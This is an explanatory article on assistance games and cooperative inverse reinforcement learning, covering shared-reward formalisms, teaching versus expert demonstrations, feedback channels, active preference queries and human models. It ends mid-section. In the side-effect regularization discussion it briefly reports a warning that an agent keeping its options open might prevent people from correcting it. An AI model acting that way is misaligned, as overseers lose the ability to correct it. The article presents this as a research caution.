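# Learning human preferences cooperatively through interaction in reinforcement learning

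## Setting up the interaction as a game with a shared reward

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition, and many papers still use its name for the game, CIRL. The paper was a response to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. A robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the inferred reward as its own ends up trying to get coffee for itself. Someone making coffee efficiently is also a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the backup supplies are.

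Formally, the game consists of a set of states S, a set of actions for each player, a rule T giving the probabilities of the next state once both have acted, a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a prior over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The starting state and θ are drawn from the prior. The person sees both, but the assistant sees only the state. At each step, the two choose actions, receive the same reward and observe each other's actions. The assistant's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can depend on the whole history of states and actions, and the person's policy can also depend on θ. The aim is to find the pair of policies that maximizes the expected discounted sum of R. Teaching and learning earn no separate reward, but they increase this sum because a better-informed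 assistant earns more for both players.

### What the designer has to decide

The set Θ limits what the assistant can believe about the person. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a forerunner of CIRL, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) used a short list of goals, such as the dishes a cook might be making or the folders a computer user might be looking for. θ can also be a vector of weights on features of the state, which suits rewards that trade several things off. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) let θ be an entire target building in the video game Minecraft, a grid of blocks with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, and they suggest that for a coding assistant θ could be the set of tests a program must pass. A larger Θ makes the belief harder to store and update, but a smaller one may leave out what the person wants. All of these examples assume that θ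 stays the same for the whole game, although real preferences may change.

How much the assistant can help depends heavily on the prior over Θ. Laidlaw and colleagues drew their goals from a dataset of Minecraft houses and held some houses out for testing. Such a prior lets an assistant dig a foundation with very little information about the particular house, though the final decorations require specific information. The definition assumes that both players know the prior. Fern and colleagues point out that an assistant deployed to unknown users doesn't have this distribution and must estimate both it and the user's habits from experience.

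Turn order determines how soon the assistant can react. In the 2016 definition, both players move at once, so the assistant can respond to an action only on the next step. In Fern and colleagues' model, the user and assistant alternate turns, which suits filing email or opening doors but rules out working at the same time. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had the user move a joystick and the robot arm respond within the same step, fifty times a second.

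The horizon, the number of steps before the game ends, determines how valuable information about θ is, because the assistant can use it only in the remaining steps. The designer can also split the game into a teaching phase and a later phase in which the assistant works alone, a version Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call apprenticeship CIRL. It covers the familiar practice of demonstrating a task to a robot and then having the robot do it on its own.

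### Why a belief is enough to remember

When several players with different information act for a common reward, they face a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). General algorithms for solving these take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem, because each player has to reason about everything the others might have seen privately, and the possible private histories multiply at every step. But in an assistance game, both players see the state and all the actions, and the only private information is θ, which the person learns once, at the start.

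Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this using a technique from decentralised control. They introduced a coordinator who sees only what both players can see, and so does not see θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that specifies an action for each value of θ. The person applies the rule to the true θ and acts. The coordinator observes the action and rules out every θ for which the rule prescribed a different one. Because the coordinator is a single decision-maker with a partly hidden state, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to contain each player's history.

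It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief, its probability distribution over Θ. The assistant can therefore discard the history once it has updated its belief. To do so, it multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results to sum to one. The person's policy depends on the state, θ and, in general, the assistant's belief. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the claim that an optimal person needs only the state and θ, but the paper's corollary includes the belief. The difference matters in long games, where a person has no reason to give up reward to teach the assistant what it has already learned.

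The game is easier to solve than a Dec-POMDP, but it can still be hard. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the assistant and a rule that gives the person an action for each possible value of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number of joint choices per step as |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴿ|. With three actions each and ten candidate values of θ, that is 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147. Faster methods exist, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes planning over beliefs as intractable for an assistant that must respond at run time.

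The reduction also assumes that the two players agreed on a complete plan before the person saw θ. The coordinator who hands out lookup rules represents that agreement. A small example shows what such a plan gains and what happens without one.

### Paperclips and staples

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends. The person makes so few items that their choice is mainly useful as a signal to the assistant about θ.

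The assistant learns nothing more about θ after the person's move, so its best action is the one that earns the most reward at the mean θ under its belief. For example, if the person made two staples whenever θ was below 1/3, an assistant that saw two staples would believe θ was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/3 and act as though it were 1/6.

Suppose the person demonstrates like an expert, which here means choosing whatever gives the most immediate reward, as if no one were learning from the choice. The reward is 2(1 − θ) for two staples, 1 for one of each, and 2θ for two paperclips. An expert therefore makes two staples when θ is below ½, two paperclips when it is above ½, and one of each only when it is exactly ½. An assistant that expects an expert and sees two staples concludes that θ is below ½, with a mean of ¼. It then makes 90 staples, because their expected reward is 90 ×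 ¾ = 67.5, compared with 50 for the even split.

Now let θ be 0.49, so that the person very slightly prefers staples. If the assistant expects an expert, the three possible demonstrations lead to these results:

| The person makes | Earned by the person's items | The assistant makes | Earned by the assistant's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples (expert) | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
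| 1 of each (instructive) | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The assistant can infer from the expert demonstration which item the person prefers, but not that the preference is weak. The person gains 4.10 on the second move by giving up 0.02 on the first.

The same comparison shows when teaching is worth the immediate reward it gives up. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. These are equal when θ = 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, making two paperclips and making one of each are equal when θ = 51/92, about 0.554. The person should make one of each for any θ between these thresholds. Knowing this gives the assistant no reason to change its replies. If the person makes two staples, θ is below 41/92 and making 90 staples is still best. If the person makes one of each, θ lies in a range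 centred on ½ and the even split is still best. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give these thresholds for the optimal equilibrium.

An expert demonstration is therefore not always the best one, even for an assistant that expects experts. In this game, the reward averaged over the prior is 69 with expert demonstrations, about 69.27 with instructive ones, and about 69.28 if the assistant knows θ from the start. Instructive demonstrations recover nearly all of the loss, but the loss is under half a percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert demonstrations are suboptimal in some games, but the proof doesn't estimate by how much in general. A longer horizon widens the range in which instructive demonstrations are better, though only slightly here. If the assistant repeated its turn indefinitely, the thresholds would move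 out to 4/9 and 5/9.

The example also shows why it helps to agree on a code beforehand. Suppose the two players had settled on the opposite code, in which two paperclips mean "I prefer staples". That code is also stable. If the assistant follows it, a person who cares only for staples does best to make two paperclips, giving up 2 staples to receive 90. But if the person follows the natural code and the assistant follows the reversed one, the same person makes two staples, receives 90 worthless paperclips, and ends with a reward of 2 instead of the 92 available had both followed the natural code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program both players with a set policy, and they leave the question of how two independent players reach compatible policies to later work.

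*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) quantifies the benefit of agreeing in advance on an encoding that links the person's action sequences to the assistant's policies. In a repeated game where the person and assistant each learn separately, their cumulative shortfall relative to (1 − 1/e), or about 63%, of the optimum grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If they share the encoding from the start, the shortfall grows roughly as √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, sharing the encoding reduces the shortfall from 1,000 to 100.

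### Demonstrations in a navigation task

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested whether instructive demonstrations help in a larger problem. The world was a two-dimensional grid, and the reward in each cell was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, with θ as the weights. In the first half of the game, the person steered the robot from the middle of the map. In the second half, the robot started from a random cell and acted alone, using maximum-entropy IRL, a standard IRL method, to estimate θ from the person's demonstration.

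The researchers compared two simulated people. The expert maximised reward. The instructive person chose the path τ that maximised φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖², where φ(τ) counts the features met along the path and φ_θ is the count the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. The weight η sets how much reward the person gives up to look typical of that θ. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best cell and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where the peak was. The instructive path visited both high-reward areas.

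Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the instructive person did better on all three measures. The main one was regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew θ. The other two measured how far the inferred reward was from the true one. On those two, the instructive person's advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers took to mean that fewer features are easier to teach. The result is solid for this setup, but both "people" were programs, and the instructive one knew which algorithm the robot was running. The experiment did not test whether human teachers behave this way.

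A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be, which the parameter λ controls in maximum-entropy IRL. At λ = 0 the robot treats behaviour as random and learns nothing, and at very large λ it expects perfect behaviour. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects perfect behaviour also expects many values of θ to produce exactly the same path, so the person cannot show it which of those values is correct. If the robot allows for some noise, it can learn from small differences between paths.

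### Fixing the person's policy

Designers can avoid the coordination problem by deciding in advance how the person behaves. Once the person's policy is a known function of the state and θ, the person becomes part of the environment. The assistant then faces a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state and the person's actions are evidence about it. Laidlaw and colleagues call this an assistance POMDP and credit the result to Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). The solution to this POMDP is the best response to that particular person. A coordinator no longer has to choose among lookup rules, so in the example with three actions each and ten values of θ, the assistant has 3 choices per step instead of 177,147.

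Fixing the person's policy also removes their reason to teach. The person behaves the same way however the assistant interprets the behaviour, so a designer who wants the instructive demonstrations of the paperclip game has to write them into the policy by hand.

An assistance POMDP can still be very hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing optimal actions in their hidden-goal version is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, even when only the person's behaviour is random and the environment is deterministic. They describe the cases behind the proof as pathological because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. People who pursue their goals with some competence are easier to assist.

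### Learning the reward first, or learning while helping

A more common design uses two modules. One estimates what the person wants by asking questions or watching demonstrations, and the other maximises reward according to that estimate. Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2020 paper, calls this design reward learning and compared it on the podcast TalkRL with assistance, in which a single policy does both jobs. That policy learns about θ only to the extent that learning improves its later actions. Reward learning is equivalent to the special case of an assistance game in which all the communication comes before the acting.

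Shah argues that alternating between the modules, for example with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, does not close the gap, because neither module can take the other's plans into account. Shah notes, however, that the comparison is between optimal agents, and that computing the optimal assistant is intractable for all but small problems. The comparison also concerns what a system does once it is running, and Shah adds that training on human feedback could produce either kind of system.

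Combining reward learning with acting changes which questions the assistant asks. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to determine θ before it starts work. It asks what time the owner likes dinner, what colour they would want the house painted, and where they would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All of these questions bear on the reward function. An assistant that plans ahead can tell that aliens will probably never arrive, so it leaves that question until there is some sign of them.

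The paperclip game illustrates the same point numerically. Before the person moves, the assistant's best guess earns 50 on average, and knowing θ exactly would raise that to about 67.8. After an instructive person makes two staples, knowing θ exactly would change the assistant's decision only if θ were between 4/9 and 41/92, an interval about 0.001 wide, so the information is worth less than a thousandth of a staple. The assistant can therefore start making staples without asking anything more, although a module designed to estimate θ would still have almost half the range left to narrow down.

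A robot following a joint policy can also do useful work while it waits for an answer. In another of Shah's examples, Alice has asked a robot for a pie, but she is at the office and can't be reached, and the robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three need the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A reward learner cannot follow this plan, because it has to ask all its questions before it starts baking.

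Waiting well sometimes means leaving things alone. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied a game in which the person says nothing until a random moment and then reveals θ completely. They proved that until then the best assistant trades off two quantities: the reward it expects given its uncertainty, and its ability to do well afterwards, averaged over all the goals it might turn out to have. If the reveal comes with the same probability p at every step, the trade-off becomes an ordinary reward for each state,

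R′(s) = (1 − p) × (average reward at s) + p × (average best achievable value from s),

with the discount factor reduced to (1 − p)γ. The averages run over the candidate reward functions. With p near zero the assistant simply pursues the average reward, and as p rises it puts more weight on keeping options open. The problem no longer has a hidden state, so standard methods solve it efficiently.

Turner and colleagues tested whether this criterion picks out careful behaviour by scoring two agents in small gridworlds, where the agents received the true goal at step 10 of 20. One agent maximised the stated reward. The other, more cautious agent was penalised whenever an action changed how well it could pursue 20 randomly drawn goals. In a world where the agent could shove a crate irreversibly into a corner, the cautious agent scored higher for 78% of 1,000 random true goals. In a world where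 it could bump into a pacing human, it scored higher for 49%, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also assume that the correction arrives whatever the assistant does. Without that assumption, they warn, an agent trying to keep its options open might prevent people from correcting it.

The third gain is that the robot can start helping before the goal is clear. Shah's robot sees Alice collecting ingredients and gets out the mixing bowl while she is still making the pie, whereas a reward learner would watch her make a whole pie and help with the next one. In shared autonomy, where a user and a robot control an arm together, the usual controller predicts a single goal and begins to help once it is confident. Javdani and colleagues tested such a controller in a feeding task, where users steered a fork towards one of three bites of food. It helped for only 31% of the time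 on average and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold.

Their alternative treats the goal as the hidden state of a POMDP. For each possible goal g, it computes the cost Q_g of completing the task after a given robot movement. It then picks the movement with the lowest average cost, Σ b(g)·Q_g, where b(g) is the current probability of g. When the bites lie close together, moving the fork towards all of them and turning it the right way up is useful whichever one the user wants. The method is an approximation that assumes all uncertainty will vanish at the next step, so it never acts to gather information. This suits a joystick, which constantly supplies new evidence, but would not suit the pie, where someone has to ask. Javdani and colleagues counted only the user's inputs as evidence, because counting the robot's own movements would have reinforced its existing estimate of the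 goal.

In a grasping study with ten participants experienced in robotics, this method was faster than the predict-then-act controller and needed less joystick input. But participants felt less in control, and their ratings tended to favor the slower system, though the difference was not statistically significant. One said the faster robot felt as if it had "a mind of its own". In the harder feeding task, with 23 participants, users succeeded more often with the new method and preferred it. The robot's cost function in both studies measured only distance to the target. If a person also cares about being in control, that preference belongs in R, and a robot scored on R would sometimes do better by helping less.

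## Choosing what the person can say or do, and when to ask

The feeding robot used joystick input to learn what its user wanted, and the pie-making robot used Alice's answer. A designer can also let the person demonstrate the task, compare two attempts, push the robot's arm, give a score, or just do their share of the work. These channels differ in how much they reveal about θ, how much of the person's time they take, and how easily the assistant misreads them.

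### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all of these as the same kind of evidence. Whatever the person does, they pick one option c from a set C of things they could have done. A grounding function ψ then translates each option into a trajectory, the sequence of states and robot actions that the option stands for. The translation is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories and has no score for a shove or a sentence. The model assumes that the person tends to pick the better options but sometimes errs:

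P(c | θ) = exp(β·r(ψ(c); θ)) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′); θ)).

The sum runs over every option c′ in C, and r is the total reward of a trajectory. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and makes fewer mistakes as β increases. The assistant then updates its belief as it does after any other action by the person.

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a table, and the assistant considers the arm's owner equally likely to want the cup carried low or high. For an owner who wants it low, a lower path is worth 1, the current path 0 and a higher path −1. For an owner who wants it high, the signs are reversed. Let β be 1.

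In a comparison, the assistant shows the current path and the lower path and asks which is better. Each option is already a trajectory, so the grounding maps it to itself. An owner who likes the cup low picks the lower path with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and an owner who likes the cup high picks that path with probability 0.27. If the owner picks the lower path, the assistant's belief in "low" rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

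In a correction, the owner pushes the arm down while it moves. The push displaces the arm at only one moment, so the grounding has to extend it to the rest of the movement. Jeon and colleagues use the path that keeps the same start and end, passes through the displaced point and stays as close as possible to the original. Suppose this gives the lower path. The owner could also have pushed up or left the arm alone, so C now has three options. An owner who likes the cup low pushes down with probability e/(e + 1 + 1/e) = 0.67, and one who likes it high does so with probability 0.09, so belief in "low" rises to 0.88.

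The push is stronger evidence than the comparison only because the assistant assumes that the owner could have pushed up. If the arm was already at the top of the owner's reach, the owner could only push down or do nothing, and the belief should have risen only to 0.73. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. An unstated set of options lets the person choose among far more possibilities than anyone could display, but nobody observes the set, and the designer may get it wrong.

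The same two ingredients cover feedback that looks nothing like a choice between trajectories:

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The trajectories on display | The one they picked |
| Physical correction | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent to fit the push |
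| Instruction | Every instruction the robot can interpret | Any trajectory consistent with the words |
| Approval or disapproval | +1 or −1 | The robot's trajectory, or the one the person expected |
| Off switch | Off, or no action | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |

### What each channel reveals and where it misleads

A demonstration is a choice from an enormous set, so it can reveal a lot. In a small grid with a rug, Jeon and colleagues show that one demonstration rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, dirtying it or avoiding the goal. A comparison of two paths that both reached the goal ruled out only the rewards that favour the rug. But demonstrations are hard to give. Sadigh notes in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017) that people can't coordinate the seven joints of a robot arm at once, and that drivers can only show a car how they drive, which may differ from how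 they want it to drive. Studies cited in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) suggest that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, so an assistant could predict someone's driving perfectly and still be wrong about their preferences. People who act efficiently may also teach badly, as in the paperclip game.

Comparisons require the person only to recognise good behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, and much less when the two options are nearly as good as each other. Clips can also leave out context. The system trained with human feedback never got past the first level of the video game Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of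 that game are confusing to judge.

A person only has to make corrections when something goes wrong. Corrections show how the person would change the current behaviour, but little about anything they leave alone. In the grid example, a correction gave no information about the goal because every corrected path still ended there. Verbal corrections can also be obeyed in ways the person didn't intend. A robot that stands still forever has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. An assistant can infer this by comparing the instruction with others the person might have given, but not by looking only for trajectories consistent with it.

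Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores, though scores seem to carry more information. They also tested exact scores computed from the true reward, which avoid human inconsistency. In simulated robotics tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons still did much better than one trained on these scores, probably because rewards there vary so much in size. In Atari games, neither was consistently better. Simple approval and disapproval also mislead, because people judge a robot against what they expected of it. Someone who expected excellent work may mark good work −1, and a robot that takes the mark literally will learn to avoid good work. The formula can correct for this only if the robot has a reasonable guess about the person's expectations.

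The assistant can also ask about θ directly. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about individual features to comparisons of simulated drives, and this made learning faster than using comparisons alone. Its reward had seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. Such questions cover only the listed features, so someone who cares mainly about smooth braking can't say so if braking isn't listed.

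Ordinary work on the task takes no extra time, and even the traces it leaves are informative. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that finds a spotless carpet beside a paved path and infers that people have been avoiding the carpet. But people also act out of habit or to make up for the assistant, so their actions can mislead it about what they want. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, warn that a user may learn to anticipate an assistant's poor choices and work around them, which makes the choices look good.

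A system can combine feedback from several channels. If the pieces of feedback are independent given θ, the assistant multiplies their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and a table, with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A designer first supplied a reward function that worked in two training environments. Many candidates fit that reward function there but led to quite different behaviour in two new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate gave the right behaviour in all four. Jeon and colleagues add that the person's choice of channel is also evidence. Someone who reaches for the off switch has chosen not to give the robot a gentle push, which suggests that the robot was doing something a push could not fix.

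### The first systems to choose their own comparisons

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, built a system that generated each comparison from scratch. The person watched two short simulated drives that began in the same traffic and said which they preferred. The reward was a weighted sum of five features: keeping to the road, keeping in lane, speed, heading and avoiding the other car. The initial belief was uniform over all weight vectors of length at most 1, and each answer updated it through the comparison formula. The system chose each question using a criterion called volume removal, searching for the pair of drives that would remove the most probability from the belief whichever answer the person gave.

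The researchers tested the system on a simulated person who answered according to known weights. Its estimate came closer to those weights than the estimates of two other versions, one that didn't optimise its questions and one that picked the best question from a ready-made set. Both differences were highly significant. The advantage over the ready-made set disappeared when the algorithms no longer had to produce drives that a real car could follow, so composing questions from scratch seems to matter mainly when physical constraints make good questions hard to find.

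In a small usability study, people each answered ten questions, starting from a reference set of weights. They preferred driving based on the learned weights to driving based on altered ones. But most ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the system could adapt to individuals. Sadigh blames the limited features and simulator.

Christiano and colleagues applied comparisons to much larger problems, using a neural network as the reward function. Their system ran three processes in parallel. One trained a policy to maximise the predicted reward. Another cut the policy's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and sent pairs of them to a person. The third fitted the reward network to the person's answers, again with the comparison formula, but assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback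 (RLHF), which fits a reward model to people's judgements and trains a policy to score well on it. Christiano and colleagues describe it as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as perfect simulated ones to equally efficient. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. Each human-feedback result on the benchmark tasks comes from a single training run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

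In this work, 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The experiments therefore used the shortest clips for which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

Their method of choosing questions was less successful. They trained three reward networks, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They called the method a crude approximation and wrote that a system should ideally choose questions by their expected value of information.

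The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes planned assistance, which arrives at a set time, from interactive assistance, which can arrive at any point while the learner is running. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the policy soon reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The full system requested comparisons throughout training, at a gradually falling rate.

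### Questions the person can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified a flaw in volume removal. With two options, maximising the volume removed amounts to finding a question whose two answers are equally likely. A question that shows the same trajectory twice meets this condition, and the paper proved that it is an optimal choice under the criterion. The method had worked in practice only because its search tended to get stuck on other, more useful questions.

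Nearly identical options cause the same problem. Suppose a robot is learning how fast its owner would like it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the question with the highest expected information gain:

I(θ; answer) = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ).

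Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the assistant can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure of the answer even though they know their own θ. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the assistant can't predict. If both answers are equally likely and the person answers correctly 95% of the time, the question yields 0.71 bits. If they are right only 55% of the time, it yields 0.007 bits, and if both options are the same trajectory, it yields none.

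*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two criteria on simulated users in four environments, including a driving task and a Fetch robot. Learning was significantly faster with information gain in all four. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain, especially early on, which helps explain the faster learning. Bıyık and colleagues then tried both kinds of question on real people, who reported that those chosen by information gain were easier to answer.

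The same calculation can choose which type of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues let an algorithm in simulated grid worlds request either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever it expected to rule out more candidate rewards. Demonstrations were best at first, when the algorithm knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone and needed fewer requests than comparisons alone. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had already used this order, but set it by hand. Jeon and colleagues counted each demonstration or comparison as one request, although a demonstration usually takes a person much longer. If they had measured the person's time instead, the switch to comparisons might have come sooner.

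### Questions worth asking

Information gain counts everything the assistant learns, even when, as with the household robot's question about aliens, the answer makes no difference to what it does. The value of information counts only the improvement in reward:

value of a question = expected reward of the best action after the answer − expected reward of the best action now.

Suppose the person has one of four equally likely goals, A to D. The assistant has two actions. One pays 1 if the goal is A or B, and the other pays 1 if it is C or D. Without asking, either action earns 0.5 on average. The assistant can ask one of two questions, at a cost of 0.2:

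| Question | Information gained | Expected reward after the answer | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "A or B, or C or D?" | 1 bit | 1 | 0.8 |
| "A or C, or B or D?" | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The answer to either question halves the number of possible goals. The answer to the first also shows the assistant which action to take. The answer to the second still leaves one possible goal for each action, so the assistant can't choose any better than before and has lost 0.2 by asking.

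The distinction also affects when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when every question's score is negative. The cost can reflect the time needed to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. But this requires setting how much reward a bit is worth, and no single value is right in the example, because one question's bit is worth 0.5 and the other's is worth nothing. If a bit is valued at 1 and each question has a cost of 0.2, the learner asks both questions and ends with a reward of 0.6 after costs, whereas asking only the first would have left 0.8.

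Information gain has two advantages. First, it can help when an assistant does not know what it will have to do later. If a new action becomes available that gives a reward of 2 for goal A and nothing for the others, the second question raises the expected reward by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75, which exceeds the 0.2 penalty for asking it. Second, information gain works well when the assistant chooses its questions one at a time. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, with a finite set of questions and no sampling error, this approach gathers at least 95% of the information in the best sequence if the assistant may ask about three times as many questions as that sequence contains. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that asking other questions first never increases the information gained from a question.

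The value of information lacks this property. Suppose the only available questions are "A or C, or B or D?" and "A or D, or B or C?". Neither alone raises the expected reward above 0.5, so an assistant that values them separately asks neither. Together they identify the goal exactly, which raises the reward to 1. An assistant that plans two questions ahead would ask both and end with 0.6, after a total penalty of 0.4 for asking. In general, finding the true value of a question requires planning for everything that might follow it, which means solving the assistance POMDP.

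Practical systems often use a threshold to decide when to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) tested one in a simulated car on a crowded motorway. The car could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on, and its policies covered a range of preferences about speed, lane and following distance. A single constant controlled how readily it asked for help while driving. Varying this constant gave the best score available for each number of questions, and the method outperformed the alternatives across this range. The "expert" who answered was a trained network with access to the true preferences, so the experiment gives little evidence of how a human passenger would react to the interruptions.

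### The interface as part of the design

How much a question burdens the person depends heavily on how they receive and answer it. Gori and colleagues give designers a way to include this in the decision problem. They divide an interface into a passive part, the task, and an active part, the assistant. The task changes predictably when someone acts on it, while the assistant chooses its own actions. In an email program, the inbox is the task, and the component that sorts messages or suggests replies is the assistant. In each round, the user observes the situation, updates their internal state and acts, and then the assistant does the same. The best assistant is the one that maximises the user's total reward.

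Each of these steps can carry rewards and costs. Reading a question, working out the answer and pressing a button can each have a cost, and so can the resulting change in the task. Gori and colleagues contrast this with the older tradition of mixed-initiative systems, which weigh only the immediate costs and benefits of interrupting a user. Such a system would never ask the first of two questions if the answers are useful only together.

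An assistant can question the user through its actions, without asking anything in words. In BIGPoint, for example, the user presses left or right to move a cursor towards a target, and the assistant decides how far the cursor jumps. The assistant keeps a belief about which target the user wants and, after each press, picks the jump that should make the next press most informative. With 64 equally likely targets in a row and a user who never errs, jumping to the middle of the remaining candidates finds the target in six presses. Moving one target at a time from the end of the row would take about 32 on average. If the user presses the wrong way one time in ten, each press carries at most 0.53 bits, and the assistant needs at least 11 presses on average. Information gain suits this problem because the assistant has to identify the exact target, so any information that narrows the candidates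 is useful.

BIGPoint's reward is −1 per round, so it counts only presses. A cursor that leaps around the screen may be tiring to follow, whereas users quickly get used to one that always responds to the same movement in the same way. A designer can add a penalty for each surprising jump, and the best policy will then make the cursor jump less. Gori and colleagues did not measure how much such jumps burden users, and their examples used simulated users.

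Their second example is a program that teaches foreign vocabulary. It shows a word, and the learner tries to recall the translation. The reward comes only at the end, for the number of words the learner remembers on a set date. Each word tests the learner's memory but also provides practice, so asking changes what the program is trying to measure. If the program introduces too many words, the learner forgets most of them, and if it introduces too few, there is little to remember. A program that chose words only to improve its estimate of the learner's memory would ignore this trade-off.

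The division of labour also determines how much evidence the assistant gets. Gori and colleagues measure delegation as the share of steps the assistant takes, among those that either it or the user could carry out. As that share rises, the user does less of the ordinary work that would have revealed their preferences. For example, an email assistant that archives every newsletter can't observe which ones the user would have opened, so it may have to ask.

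The model fixes each player's possible actions in advance, which is awkward when users learn new commands as they go. An assistant that assumes its user knows every shortcut will treat their use of a slower menu as a deliberate choice. Gori and colleagues suggest including all the commands from the start and blocking those the user hasn't learned yet, so that the assistant compares what the user did only with what they knew how to do.

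## Choosing a model of how the person behaves

To infer why a person chose an action, such as opening a slow menu, the assistant needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given θ acts. The same action can support different conclusions under different models. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, the rule in Jeon and colleagues' feedback formula, where a larger β means fewer mistakes.

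Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot that watches someone cross a park and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. A literal person acts as if no one were learning from them, so if the grass is allowed, they are equally likely to take either route. A pedagogic person chooses partly to inform the robot, so if the grass is allowed, they always walk on it.

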